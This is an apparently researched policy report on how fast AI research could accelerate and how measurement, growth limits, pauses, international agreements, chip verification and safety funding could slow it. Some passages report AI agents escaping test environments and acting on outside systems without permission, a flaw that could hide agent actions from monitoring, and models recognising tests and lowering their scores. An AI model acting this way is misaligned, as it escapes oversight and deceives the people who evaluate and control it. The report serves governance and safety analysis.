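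*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures in more detail and recommends four of them for confidential reporting to governments. The last column below gives one way each could mislead.

| Measure | What a rise could mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute that runs AI models for internal research | AI is doing more of the research | Staff classify the same work differently |
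| Compute as a share of research spending | AI is replacing researchers | Chips become more expensive |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | People are handing over control | Staff become more willing to admit it |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | The research needs more oversight | Monitoring improves and catches more |

The measures work better in combination. If AI takes a larger part in major decisions while reviewers also find more faults in its work, the company has a more serious problem than either figure alone would suggest. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. This gap can widen even if staff work as hard as ever. For example, if people can review 1,000 experiments a week and AI raises the number run from 1,000 to 5,000,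 four-fifths go unreviewed.

To protect trade secrets, governments could collect totals for the whole industry. But a total can hide rapid growth at a single company. If five companies do equal amounts of automated research and one of them triples its amount, the total rises by only 40%, which could look like modest growth everywhere.

Self-reported figures also need checking. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could work inside AI companies permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. A permanent presence would help because outside studies are slow. METR's study of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. In that time, a company moving at ten times the normal pace would make more than two years' worth of normal progress.

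Auditors could also test each system before staff use it for research. Testing would add months, which would slow a takeoff directly unless the company started training the next generation before the tests ended.

### How a growth limit would work

A more direct measure is to limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues calls this a "speed limit", but the paper leaves its design open.

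The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index, and a regulator now allows 5 points a quarter, twice the old pace. The company must have each new model tested before using it for research. Without the limit, its gains would double every quarter.

| Quarter | Gain without a limit | Total | Gain with a limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
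| 1st | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2nd | 8 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| 3rd | 16 | 28 | 5 | 14 |
| 4th | 32 | 60 | 5 | 19 |

The limit cuts the company's progress in one year from six years' worth, which is a hard takeoff, to slightly less than two.

Nobody knows exactly how good a model will be until training ends, so the rule must also cover models that exceed the allowance. A model that gained 12 points would need three quarterly allowances, so the company would have to leave it idle or use a weaker version for about six months.

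The company could meanwhile keep looking for better methods without training the models that would use them. It would find fewer without stronger models to help, but those it found would build up as an overhang. If the government then lifted the limit, or the company broke it, several quarters of progress could arrive at once. A growth limit that covered only finished models could therefore make progress less smooth, so the regulator would probably have to restrict some of the research too.

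### Where measurement would defeat the limit

METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. If a law limited companies to twice the old pace, Anthropic would be well within the limit by one method and far over it by another, and it would presumably prefer the method that gave the lower estimate.

Tests also stop measuring progress once models score close to 100%, so a fast takeoff could look like a standstill. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Most existing tests cover programming and barely measure the ability to choose research ideas, which may be the last obstacle to full automation.

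A growth limit would also give companies a reason to want low test scores, whereas today they want high ones because those attract customers. A model's score depends on the tools and instructions that testers give it, so a company could lower the score by providing worse ones. The model might also lower its score without being told to, since models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour during them.

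Small updates are another problem. Kwon and Casper describe internal models that developers retrain continually and copy into many specialised variants, with no release date at which to test them. If the rule ignored changes of less than a point, a company could add 0.9 points every week and gain almost 12 in a quarter. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare every variant with the company's best model at the start of the quarter.

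Even a perfect index would miss part of the growth, because it measures how capable each model is but not how many copies a company can run. A regulator could track efficiency separately by comparing how much compute different models need to reach the same result. This is harder than running a benchmark, because the company may have to train extra models for the comparison.

The alternative is to limit the compute that a company spends on running AI researchers. Kwon and Casper think such limits would be harder to game, though they might not track risk closely. But a fixed limit wouldn't hold back a software intelligence explosion, because better software would let the same compute run more AI researchers. If the compute needed to run each one fell at the recent pace of software progress, the regulator would have to cut the limit each year to about a sixth of the previous year's level to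 keep their number constant.

These problems make a tight limit impractical, but a loose one might still work. METR's highest estimate was about 2.6 times its lowest. If errors stayed that size, a true tenfold speed-up would measure as at least 3.8-fold. A rule that stopped work only when measured progress exceeded three times the old pace would miss smaller accelerations but catch the ones most likely to produce a hard takeoff, as long as the tests could still measure progress.

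A regulator also needs a way to act on the result. Chan and colleagues propose that governments work with AI companies and data-centre operators on ways to stop particular research workloads. This would be less drastic than closing a company, because hospitals and other customers could keep using its existing models. But the operators would need to tell research workloads from workloads that serve customers, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues say a system for classifying compute use still has to be built.

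### The pauses of 2026

In summer and autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily suspended some of their work after AI agents repeatedly escaped their test environments and acted on outside computer systems without permission.

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused training models for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

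In September, OpenAI paused again. For 11 days, it stopped both training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company expected to need further pauses as the technology developed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. This pause shows that a company can switch off the kind of system that would drive a feedback loop.

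During the pause, OpenAI also tasked teams of agents with breaking out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in its software. The company fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

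These pauses are encouraging evidence that a company will stop after a serious security failure. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do in a takeoff where the systems seem to behave well but progress is too fast. OpenAI alone decided when to restart, and it lost little by pausing for 11 days because rivals were months behind. If progress were ten times faster, an 11-day pause would mean losing almost four months of progress at the normal pace, so a company would find the decision much harder.

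### Pledges to go slower

Company leaders have also called for a slower pace. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment.

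On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

Evaluators and auditors could give the public earlier warning of an acceleration. But neither the two companies' promises nor the accord sets a maximum pace, and a company that promises only to let evaluators in can still keep accelerating.

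### What stronger rules could cost

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI is that its benefits would come later. In the invented example, a company without a limit makes 60 points of progress in one year. With the limit, it needs about three years, compared with six at the old pace. A medical discovery that depended on the last of those points would come two years later than in an unrestricted takeoff, but three years earlier than at the old pace. The delay for patients might be shorter than two years, because clinical trials would take time in either case, but some patients would die during it.

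Governments could also abuse the power to stop research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. The damage would be greatest during a takeoff, when stopping rivals for a few months could put the favoured company ahead by what would take years at today's pace. Equal limits on every large developer and quick court review would make such favouritism harder, but wouldn't prevent it if the same government chose the tests.

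Ball objects that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to rules that "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI". Writing in a personal capacity on Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor by itself, which he thinks has never happened. He would use the law to keep people in control of AI development, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion at Anthropic or OpenAI.

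He adds that companies rely on AI to monitor other AI systems, defend their networks and do safety research, so a ban on using AI in AI research would stop that work too. He does support embedded evaluators, audits, and the disclosure of incidents in which companies nearly lost control.

Ball's argument is a good reason to reject a general ban but is less persuasive against a limit on speed, because weak recursion could still produce a hard takeoff. If people kept only a tenth of the work, including the choice of goals, research could go almost ten times as fast. Ball accepts that weak recursion could soon bring faster progress than anything seen so far.

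The two kinds are also hard to separate in practice. By Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI did 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, and by August its share was 26%. If that share keeps rising, a rule that applied only once AI worked entirely alone would take effect after most of the acceleration had happened.

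## Would an international agreement to slow AI make a hard takeoff less likely?

An international agreement could make a hard takeoff much less likely, but only if it limited automated AI research as well as chips and large training runs. An agreement that paused only training, while chips and algorithms kept improving, could make the eventual takeoff faster. President Trump says the United States won't slow AI down.

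The case for an international agreement is that national limits don't bind developers in other countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

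### What an agreement would have to limit

The routes to a hard takeoff depend on different inputs, so a limit that blocks one can leave another open.

| Route to a hard takeoff | What drives it | Effect of freezing the number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| A new method suddenly makes AI far more capable | Algorithm research | Small |
| Companies start using chips or methods that had piled up | Idle chips and untried methods | Stops chips piling up, but not methods |
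| AI improves its own software | Automated research on existing chips | Small, unless experiments run short of compute |
| AI designs better chips and builds more factories | Chip production | Blocks it |

A software intelligence explosion, the route that most worries Chan and colleagues, needs no new chips, so an agreement that limits only chip production might not prevent it.

Limiting the size of training runs would help more, but the limit would become less effective as algorithms improved. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If automated researchers made ten years of such progress in one year, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as a run 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as large would have a year earlier.

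An agreement therefore has to take effect before AI can do most AI research, or else control what companies do with the models they already have. Scher and colleagues want to stop before that point. They accept that afterwards, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would take more invasive inspections. Since they published their draft in November 2025, AI has taken over a substantial part of Anthropic's research, by the company's own figures, so controls on existing models may already be necessary.

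### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes limits measured in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform during training.

| Type of training | Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
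| New model | More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so retraining it from scratch would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors at the data centre would examine the code and training data for runs that need approval, and check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. An international technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. The United States and China would initially form the council overseeing this body, and each could veto its decisions. Because a veto could delay an urgent change, the body's director could lower a threshold immediately for up to 30 days.

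Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A secret training run of 10²⁴ calculations on 16 H100s would take about two years at the chips' top speed, or four years at a more realistic half of that speed.

That protection wouldn't last if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. To maintain it, inspectors would have to monitor groups of more than five chips after one year, groups of more than one or two after two years, and even single chips after three. A breakthrough could shorten this schedule with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

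For this reason, the draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable, while allowing narrow work such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on suspicious projects. But an automated researcher is harder to find and interview than a person, so this check would weaken as AI did more of the research.

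If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI project. The restrictions would stay until researchers had, among other things, years of success in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades. They acknowledge that the world would lose benefits from more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could misuse the power to monitor research.

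### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a more permissive proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a sequence that begins with each country declaring its computing infrastructure. The whole world then stops training new models, probably with inspectors checking that chips run only existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

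According to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI grows quickly in the early 2030s and then pauses again mid-decade, when models match human geniuses. Researchers use that pause to work on alignment.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until AI is safe to develop, possibly decades | Until 2040 |
| Large training runs | Banned | Paused, then resumed under joint regulation |
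| Algorithm research | Restricted | Public |
| Chips | Monitoring of any group above 16 H100s | Tracking of about 98.5% of chips |
| Response to cheating | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Each side can disable the other's chips |

Plan A would be a slowdown only compared with an intelligence explosion. World output would still grow about 200-fold in the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. But it would be a soft takeoff in AI capability, because people would have years to study systems close to human level before anyone built superintelligence.

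Publishing algorithms would reduce the reward for racing, since a company couldn't keep a discovery to itself, and would let each country see what the other was doing. But it would also give every advance to secret projects and to countries outside the agreement. Plan A tries to limit this danger by making most improvement come from larger training runs, which regulators can see, instead of from better algorithms. MIRI's approach avoids sharing advances but requires governments to suppress research, and an idea that one person can write down is much harder to control than a data centre.

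The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains how governments would see what AI companies were doing but not how they would decide what to allow. This matters for takeoff speed. If Chinese and American regulators could both see a new training method but had no rule for judging it, they might argue for months while companies used it, or block harmless work because they didn't trust each other.

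### What inspectors could check

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles. Chips are easier to count than capability. A UN brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI depends on it and governments can control the movement or design of the hardware.

Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Inspectors could use six largely independent kinds of check. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. A country that evaded one check would still have to evade the others.

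Some of this technology doesn't exist yet, and some hasn't been tested against a determined attempt to defeat it. Scher and colleagues say inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips, because methods for checking chips over a network are at an early stage. An owner could avoid new monitoring software, for example, by refusing to install it.

*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a system that wouldn't require either country to trust the other's chips. The owner of a data centre declares what its chips are doing. Inspectors then check the declaration using devices added to the data centre and a separate group of computers. Those computers can send out very little information, which protects the owner's secrets.

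Inspectors could check compliance by repeating part of the declared work and comparing the results. Suppose 1% of the computing jobs at a data centre break the rules. If inspectors repeat 500 jobs chosen at random, they have a 99% chance of including at least one that breaks the rules. They would still have to recognise it, which is difficult because AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation.

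Automated research would also be hard to detect, because a model writing code for its own successor may use the same chips in much the same way as one writing code for a bank. Even if inspectors confirmed that a data centre was only running existing models, they wouldn't know whether those models were doing AI research. Such a check would still slow the feedback loop, because AI researchers have to train models to test many of their ideas, but they could continue with small tests, theory and improvements to the software around existing models.

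amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, lists claims that inspectors might need to check. One is that the model a company uses for its own AI research is a particular version that has passed agreed tests. The group is still building tools for this work and wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most.

Even perfect checks at declared sites wouldn't find chips hidden elsewhere. Plan A might miss 1.5% of advanced chips, which would be 300,000 if the world had 20 million. Under MIRI's draft, governments would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret government facilities exist today, but they expect the search to get harder as chips spread.

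### How a pause could speed up a later takeoff

Critics of a pause worry that it would create an overhang, a stock of chips and better algorithms that companies could use all at once when the pause ended.

If governments stop large training runs for two years but restrict nothing else, AI chips can still accumulate and algorithms can still improve. If the stock of chips grows 2.5 times a year, it will be 6.25 times as large by the end of the pause. Algorithms become three times as efficient each year at the historical rate used by Scher and colleagues, while the more recent estimate from Chan and colleagues implies about six times. Over two years, algorithms would therefore become between 9 and 36 times as efficient.

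Multiplying chips by algorithms gives the growth in effective compute:

- at the slower rate, 6.25 × 9 ≈ 56 times;
- at the faster rate, 6.25 × 36 = 225 times.

A company that used all of this in a three-month training run would make two years of progress eight times as fast as usual. The pause wouldn't bring superintelligence forward, because AI would have got at least as far by that date without it. But researchers would have missed the chance to find faults in the weaker models that would have come in between.

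The extra chips could also turn a soft takeoff into a hard one, because an explosion that would have run short of compute before the pause might succeed after it. In the earlier example where labour was a poor substitute for compute (σ = 0.5), automated researchers could at most double research effort. With 6.25 times as many chips, they could raise it to at most 12.5 times today's level.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this argument about Plan A, comparing the unused potential to dry tinder. The added danger depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a failed pause could raise that risk substantially.

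### Keeping the overhang small

An agreement could also restrict what accumulates during a pause, such as algorithmic progress. In this table, restrictions on research slow that progress to 1.5x a year, which is an invented figure.

| What governments restrict for two years | Growth in chips | Improvement in algorithms | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 6.25 times | 9 to 36 times | 56 to 225 times |
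| Training runs and chip production | None | 9 to 36 times | 9 to 36 times |
| Training runs and algorithm research | 6.25 times | 2.25 times | 14 times |
| All three | None | 2.25 times | 2.25 times |

The first row probably exaggerates the overhang, because a ban on large runs would slow the algorithm research that depends on large tests. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train new models, though they would still want chips to serve customers.

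Governments could instead let companies use the accumulated compute in steps, testing the models from each step before allowing the next. If each step allowed four times as much effective compute as the last, three or four steps would use up the overhang. At one step every six months, that would take 18 months to two years.

This works only if the overhang stops growing. Fourfold steps every six months allow 16-fold growth a year, but progress in chips and algorithms at their earlier rates would add 7.5- to 15-fold to the overhang each year. Companies would need about five years to catch up if chips and algorithms improved at the slower rate, and more than 80 years at the faster one. Unless governments kept some limits on chips or research after training resumed, they would have to choose between faster steps and an overhang that lasted for decades.

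Plan A offers another answer, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". As Forethought describes it, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep working. The arrangement is mutual, so each country could disable the other's AI if it caught it cheating. This would make it much harder for either country to use the accumulated chips for a sudden sprint. But a government could also cut off its rival by mistake, or during a dispute unrelated to AI.

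A pause also gives alignment researchers time to study existing models, engineers time to improve inspections, and governments time to prepare for the next generation of models. If that work enabled companies to detect a dangerous model, or made them willing to stop when they found one, the takeoff might be slower even though companies would have more chips by then.

How much people learn during a pause depends partly on when it starts. The models closest to superintelligence are the most useful for studying it, which is a reason to wait. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so waiting for the best moment risks pausing too late. I find the argument for waiting weaker now that AI does a measurable share of AI research, since each new generation of models could shorten the time left to negotiate.

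### Agreements that leave someone out

A slowdown that bound only careful developers could make a hard takeoff more likely, because a company that refused to join could take the lead. Anthropic gave this as its reason for weakening its promise to pause.

The United States and China could avoid much of this problem if they controlled the supply of advanced chips and refused to sell to anyone outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues think the two countries could persuade nearly all others to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI, and by threatening sanctions. The agreement would also need Taiwan's cooperation because of its chip factories. Taiwan already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without being a party to the main nuclear treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

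Secret projects inside member countries would be slower than open ones because they would have fewer chips. Suppose one secret project had all the 1.5% of chips that Plan A might miss. If progress is proportional to the number of chips raised to the power 0.6, the project would take almost five years to make as much progress as a company with 20% of chips makes in one.

But a small stock of chips doesn't change r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, a secret project with AI that could do all its research would still accelerate, though it would take longer to reach any given speed. A short agreement might end before the project sped up much. For a long one to work, governments would have to find the project or keep the best algorithms out of its reach.

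Governments that won't accept limits could still take smaller steps. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing information about incidents, agreeing on which early signs of an intelligence explosion to report, and running war games. These measures could give governments time to respond and make one country less likely to mistake another's accident for an attack, though they wouldn't slow a takeoff directly. MIRI's staged proposal begins with similar exchanges of information and adds restrictions later.

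Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose that governments build an "Off Switch" before deciding whether to use it. It would consist of the laws, inspections and technical controls that countries need to halt dangerous AI work together. A government that thinks a hard takeoff unlikely could support this as insurance. Preparing early matters because the technology for verifying compliance may take longer to develop than some takeoffs would last. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* estimates that the verification technology for its plan would take one to two years.

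### Where diplomacy stands

There is some public support for stopping. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" advanced AI development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Around the same time, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary tests of advanced models.

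On 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. An incident channel is one of the smaller steps that Chan and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't limit training, chips or automated research.

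Trump has ruled out going further for now. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had promised never to "stifle" AI, days after saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Rendall and colleagues also quote him as saying that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His position could change after a serious accident, or if China offered a limit that inspectors could check.

A president who changed his mind and backed an agreement would still need help carrying it out. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own America's AI laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts can block the government from taking property. Even if an agreement took a year to negotiate, putting it into effect might take longer.

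The United States and China are still arguing about chips. According to Fudan University, as Trump left Beijing after a summit in May, he first said that the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China "didn't come up" and then said that it did. American companies want to sell the chips, but officials worry that this would help China catch up. More sales would also make any later agreement harder to verify, because inspectors would have more chips to find.

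## How does the split of money between capability and safety research change the odds?

Moving a fixed share of research effort from capability to safety would probably slow a takeoff by months, but it wouldn't change whether AI progress accelerates. It would have a larger effect on how much safety work researchers finish before AI reaches a given level. To turn an explosion into steady growth, safety's share would have to keep rising as AI improved.

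Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research tries to make them do what people intend, to detect when they don't, and to limit the damage.

### How much goes to each side?

The largest figure on the capability side is capital spending by the companies that own most of the data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. In the third quarter, the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier.

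Investors may not support such growth for long. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing a Financial Times report, says the four companies lost almost $900 billion in combined market value after their quarterly results. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion in 2026. Other foundations probably bring the philanthropic total for 2026 to somewhat less than $2 billion.

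The four companies' capital spending is about 700 times Coefficient Giving's commitments. This ratio is a poor measure of the balance between capability and safety research, because many of the new chips will serve customers and AI companies also pay for safety research.

A better comparison would show how one company divides its compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Capability research gets ten times as much compute as safety research in this model, but Gan assumed this split rather than measuring it.

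| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| $720–740 billion in 2026 | All capital spending by four companies | Leaves out researchers' pay; includes chips for customers and spending unrelated to AI |
| Over $1 billion in 2026 | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (such as training new researchers) | Leaves out other donors, governments and companies |
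| 5% of compute | Safety research at Gan's imagined company | Leaves out staff; no company reported it |

Even a company that wanted to publish its safety budget would have trouble deciding what to include, because some projects could count as either safety or capability research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its users didn't want, and also makes it a better product. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning can help people catch deception or help the company train a stronger model.

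### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety in July 2023, when it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to Superalignment, a new team set up to work out how to control AI far more capable than people.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team promised this computing power never got close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and gave the team far less, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between reviews. The shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, though it did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

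In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the roughly 25-person team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team received only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI has since described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, not to that team.

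The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. It also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could have kept it in full while safety's share of the company's compute shrank. If the company's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a pause, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be 8% of the total after one year and 0.5% after four.

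### How much would a fixed share slow a takeoff?

In the growth equation, the pace of software progress depends on research effort raised to the power λ. If a company moves a share *s* of its effort from capability to safety, the growth rate is multiplied by:

(1 − s)^λ

In the earlier example, λ was 1.40 and progress took 17 months to become ten times as fast. If the company moves 20% of its effort to safety, the growth rate falls to 0.8^1.40, or about 73%, of what it would have been. Each doubling then takes 37% longer, so the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17.

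The table also shows results for a λ of 0.6, which is probably more realistic, since Ho and Whitfill doubt that λ can be above 1. The value of r is 1.39 in both cases. The 33% row corresponds to a call by Yoshua Bengio and others, cited by Gan, for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

| Share of effort moved to safety | Growth rate if λ = 1.40 | Months until progress is ten times as fast as at the start | Growth rate if λ = 0.6 | Months until progress is ten times as fast as at the start |
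|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17 | 100% | 37 |
| 5% | 93% | 18 | 97% | 38 |
| 20% | 73% | 23 | 87% | 42 |
| 33% | 57% | 30 | 78% | 47 |
| 50% | 38% | 45 | 66% | 56 |

Moving a fifth of the effort to safety research delays the tenfold pace by five or six months in either case. That time would be valuable to people trying to understand a new system, but the acceleration still happens. Moving a fixed share lengthens every doubling by the same proportion, so each doubling is still shorter than the one before, and r doesn't change. It also only postpones the explosion in the model that Li and colleagues use.

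The delay would be shorter if some of the safety work also improved capability. If half of the effort that was moved to safety still contributed to capability research, the real reduction in capability effort would be 10%, and the 17 months in the first case would become about 20 instead of 23.

The calculation also applies only to effort that a company takes away from capability research. A donor who pays for a new safety team doesn't remove any chips from that research. The grant slows a takeoff only if it attracts researchers who would otherwise have worked on capability. It could speed one up slightly if companies use the team's results to build better models.

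### A share that rises with capability

A company could prevent the acceleration by moving more and more of its automated researchers to other work as its software improved. If it moved enough of them, the number working on capability would grow too slowly to outpace the rising difficulty of the research.

Li and colleagues calculate how much is enough. In their formula, the share of the workforce that stays in capability research falls as software quality rises:

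share kept = (software quality relative to today)^−γ

The explosion disappears once γ (gamma) reaches 1 − 1/r. With r at 1.39, this threshold is 0.28, and the company would have to use 47% of its automated workforce for other work by the time its software was ten times as good as today's. In the middle column below, the figures for tenfold and thousandfold improvements come from Li and colleagues. The rest of the table applies their formula to other values.

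| Software quality compared with today | Share that must leave capability research if r = 1.1 | If r = 1.39 | If r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19% | 47% | 68% |
| 100 times | 34% | 72% | 90% |
| 1,000 times | 47% | 85% | 97% |

At these shares, software quality in the example keeps doubling every four and a half months. That is the recent pace of progress, so it would not be a hard takeoff.

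Getting a company to do this would be hard because it would have to keep 85% of a very productive workforce away from the work that keeps it ahead of its rivals. Nobody knows r precisely, so a company might choose a schedule that is too weak to prevent an explosion or much stricter than necessary. A rule would have to set safety's share of the company's current compute and raise that share over time, whereas OpenAI tied its pledge to the compute it had on one date.

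### More safety work before the same milestone

A fixed share has a larger effect on preparedness. Suppose a company raises safety's share of its research from 5% to 20%. It then has four times as many safety researchers at any given level of software quality. If λ is 1.40, it also takes about 27% longer to reach each level. By the time its AI reaches a particular level, about five months later than it otherwise would, the company has done about five times as much safety work. If λ is 0.6, it has done about 4.4 times as much.

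Safety problems may get harder as AI becomes more capable, so five times as much work doesn't necessarily make AI five times as safe. Li and colleagues model this as a race between capability and oversight, which covers alignment, control and monitoring. In their model, oversight research has its own λ and β, and it keeps up in the long run if and only if λ minus β is at least as large for oversight as for capability.

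In the earlier example, λ − β for capability is 1.40 − 1.01, or 0.39. If λ were 1.0 and β were 0.8 for oversight, the difference would be only 0.2. Oversight would then keep falling further behind as capability approached infinity, whether its fixed share of funding was 5% or 50%.

Slowing capability growth to a steady rate doesn't guarantee that oversight keeps up. In another of their examples, the share of the workforce assigned to oversight rises towards 100%, and capability grows at a constant rate. But oversight is so much harder to improve that it grows only about as fast as the square root of capability. If both start at 1, oversight is only about 13 when capability reaches 100.

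Li and colleagues stress that these results don't make fixed safety spending useless. A larger share can improve oversight at the levels AI does reach. They suggest measuring how productive oversight research is, as well as how much money it gets. Without that information, a company can't tell whether a 20% share would be ample or far too small.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

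A company can also get compute for safety research by using less to serve customers. Capability then advances on its original schedule, so the only benefit is better preparation. If the compute comes from capability research instead, the company gets more safety work and a slower takeoff.

Gan asks which source reduces the risk of catastrophe more for each unit of service that customers lose. Customers also lose out when capability research slows, because better models arrive later and extra chips may too. Research uses half the compute of Gan's imagined company. If all of it can serve customers as soon as the research finishes, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot from any delay.

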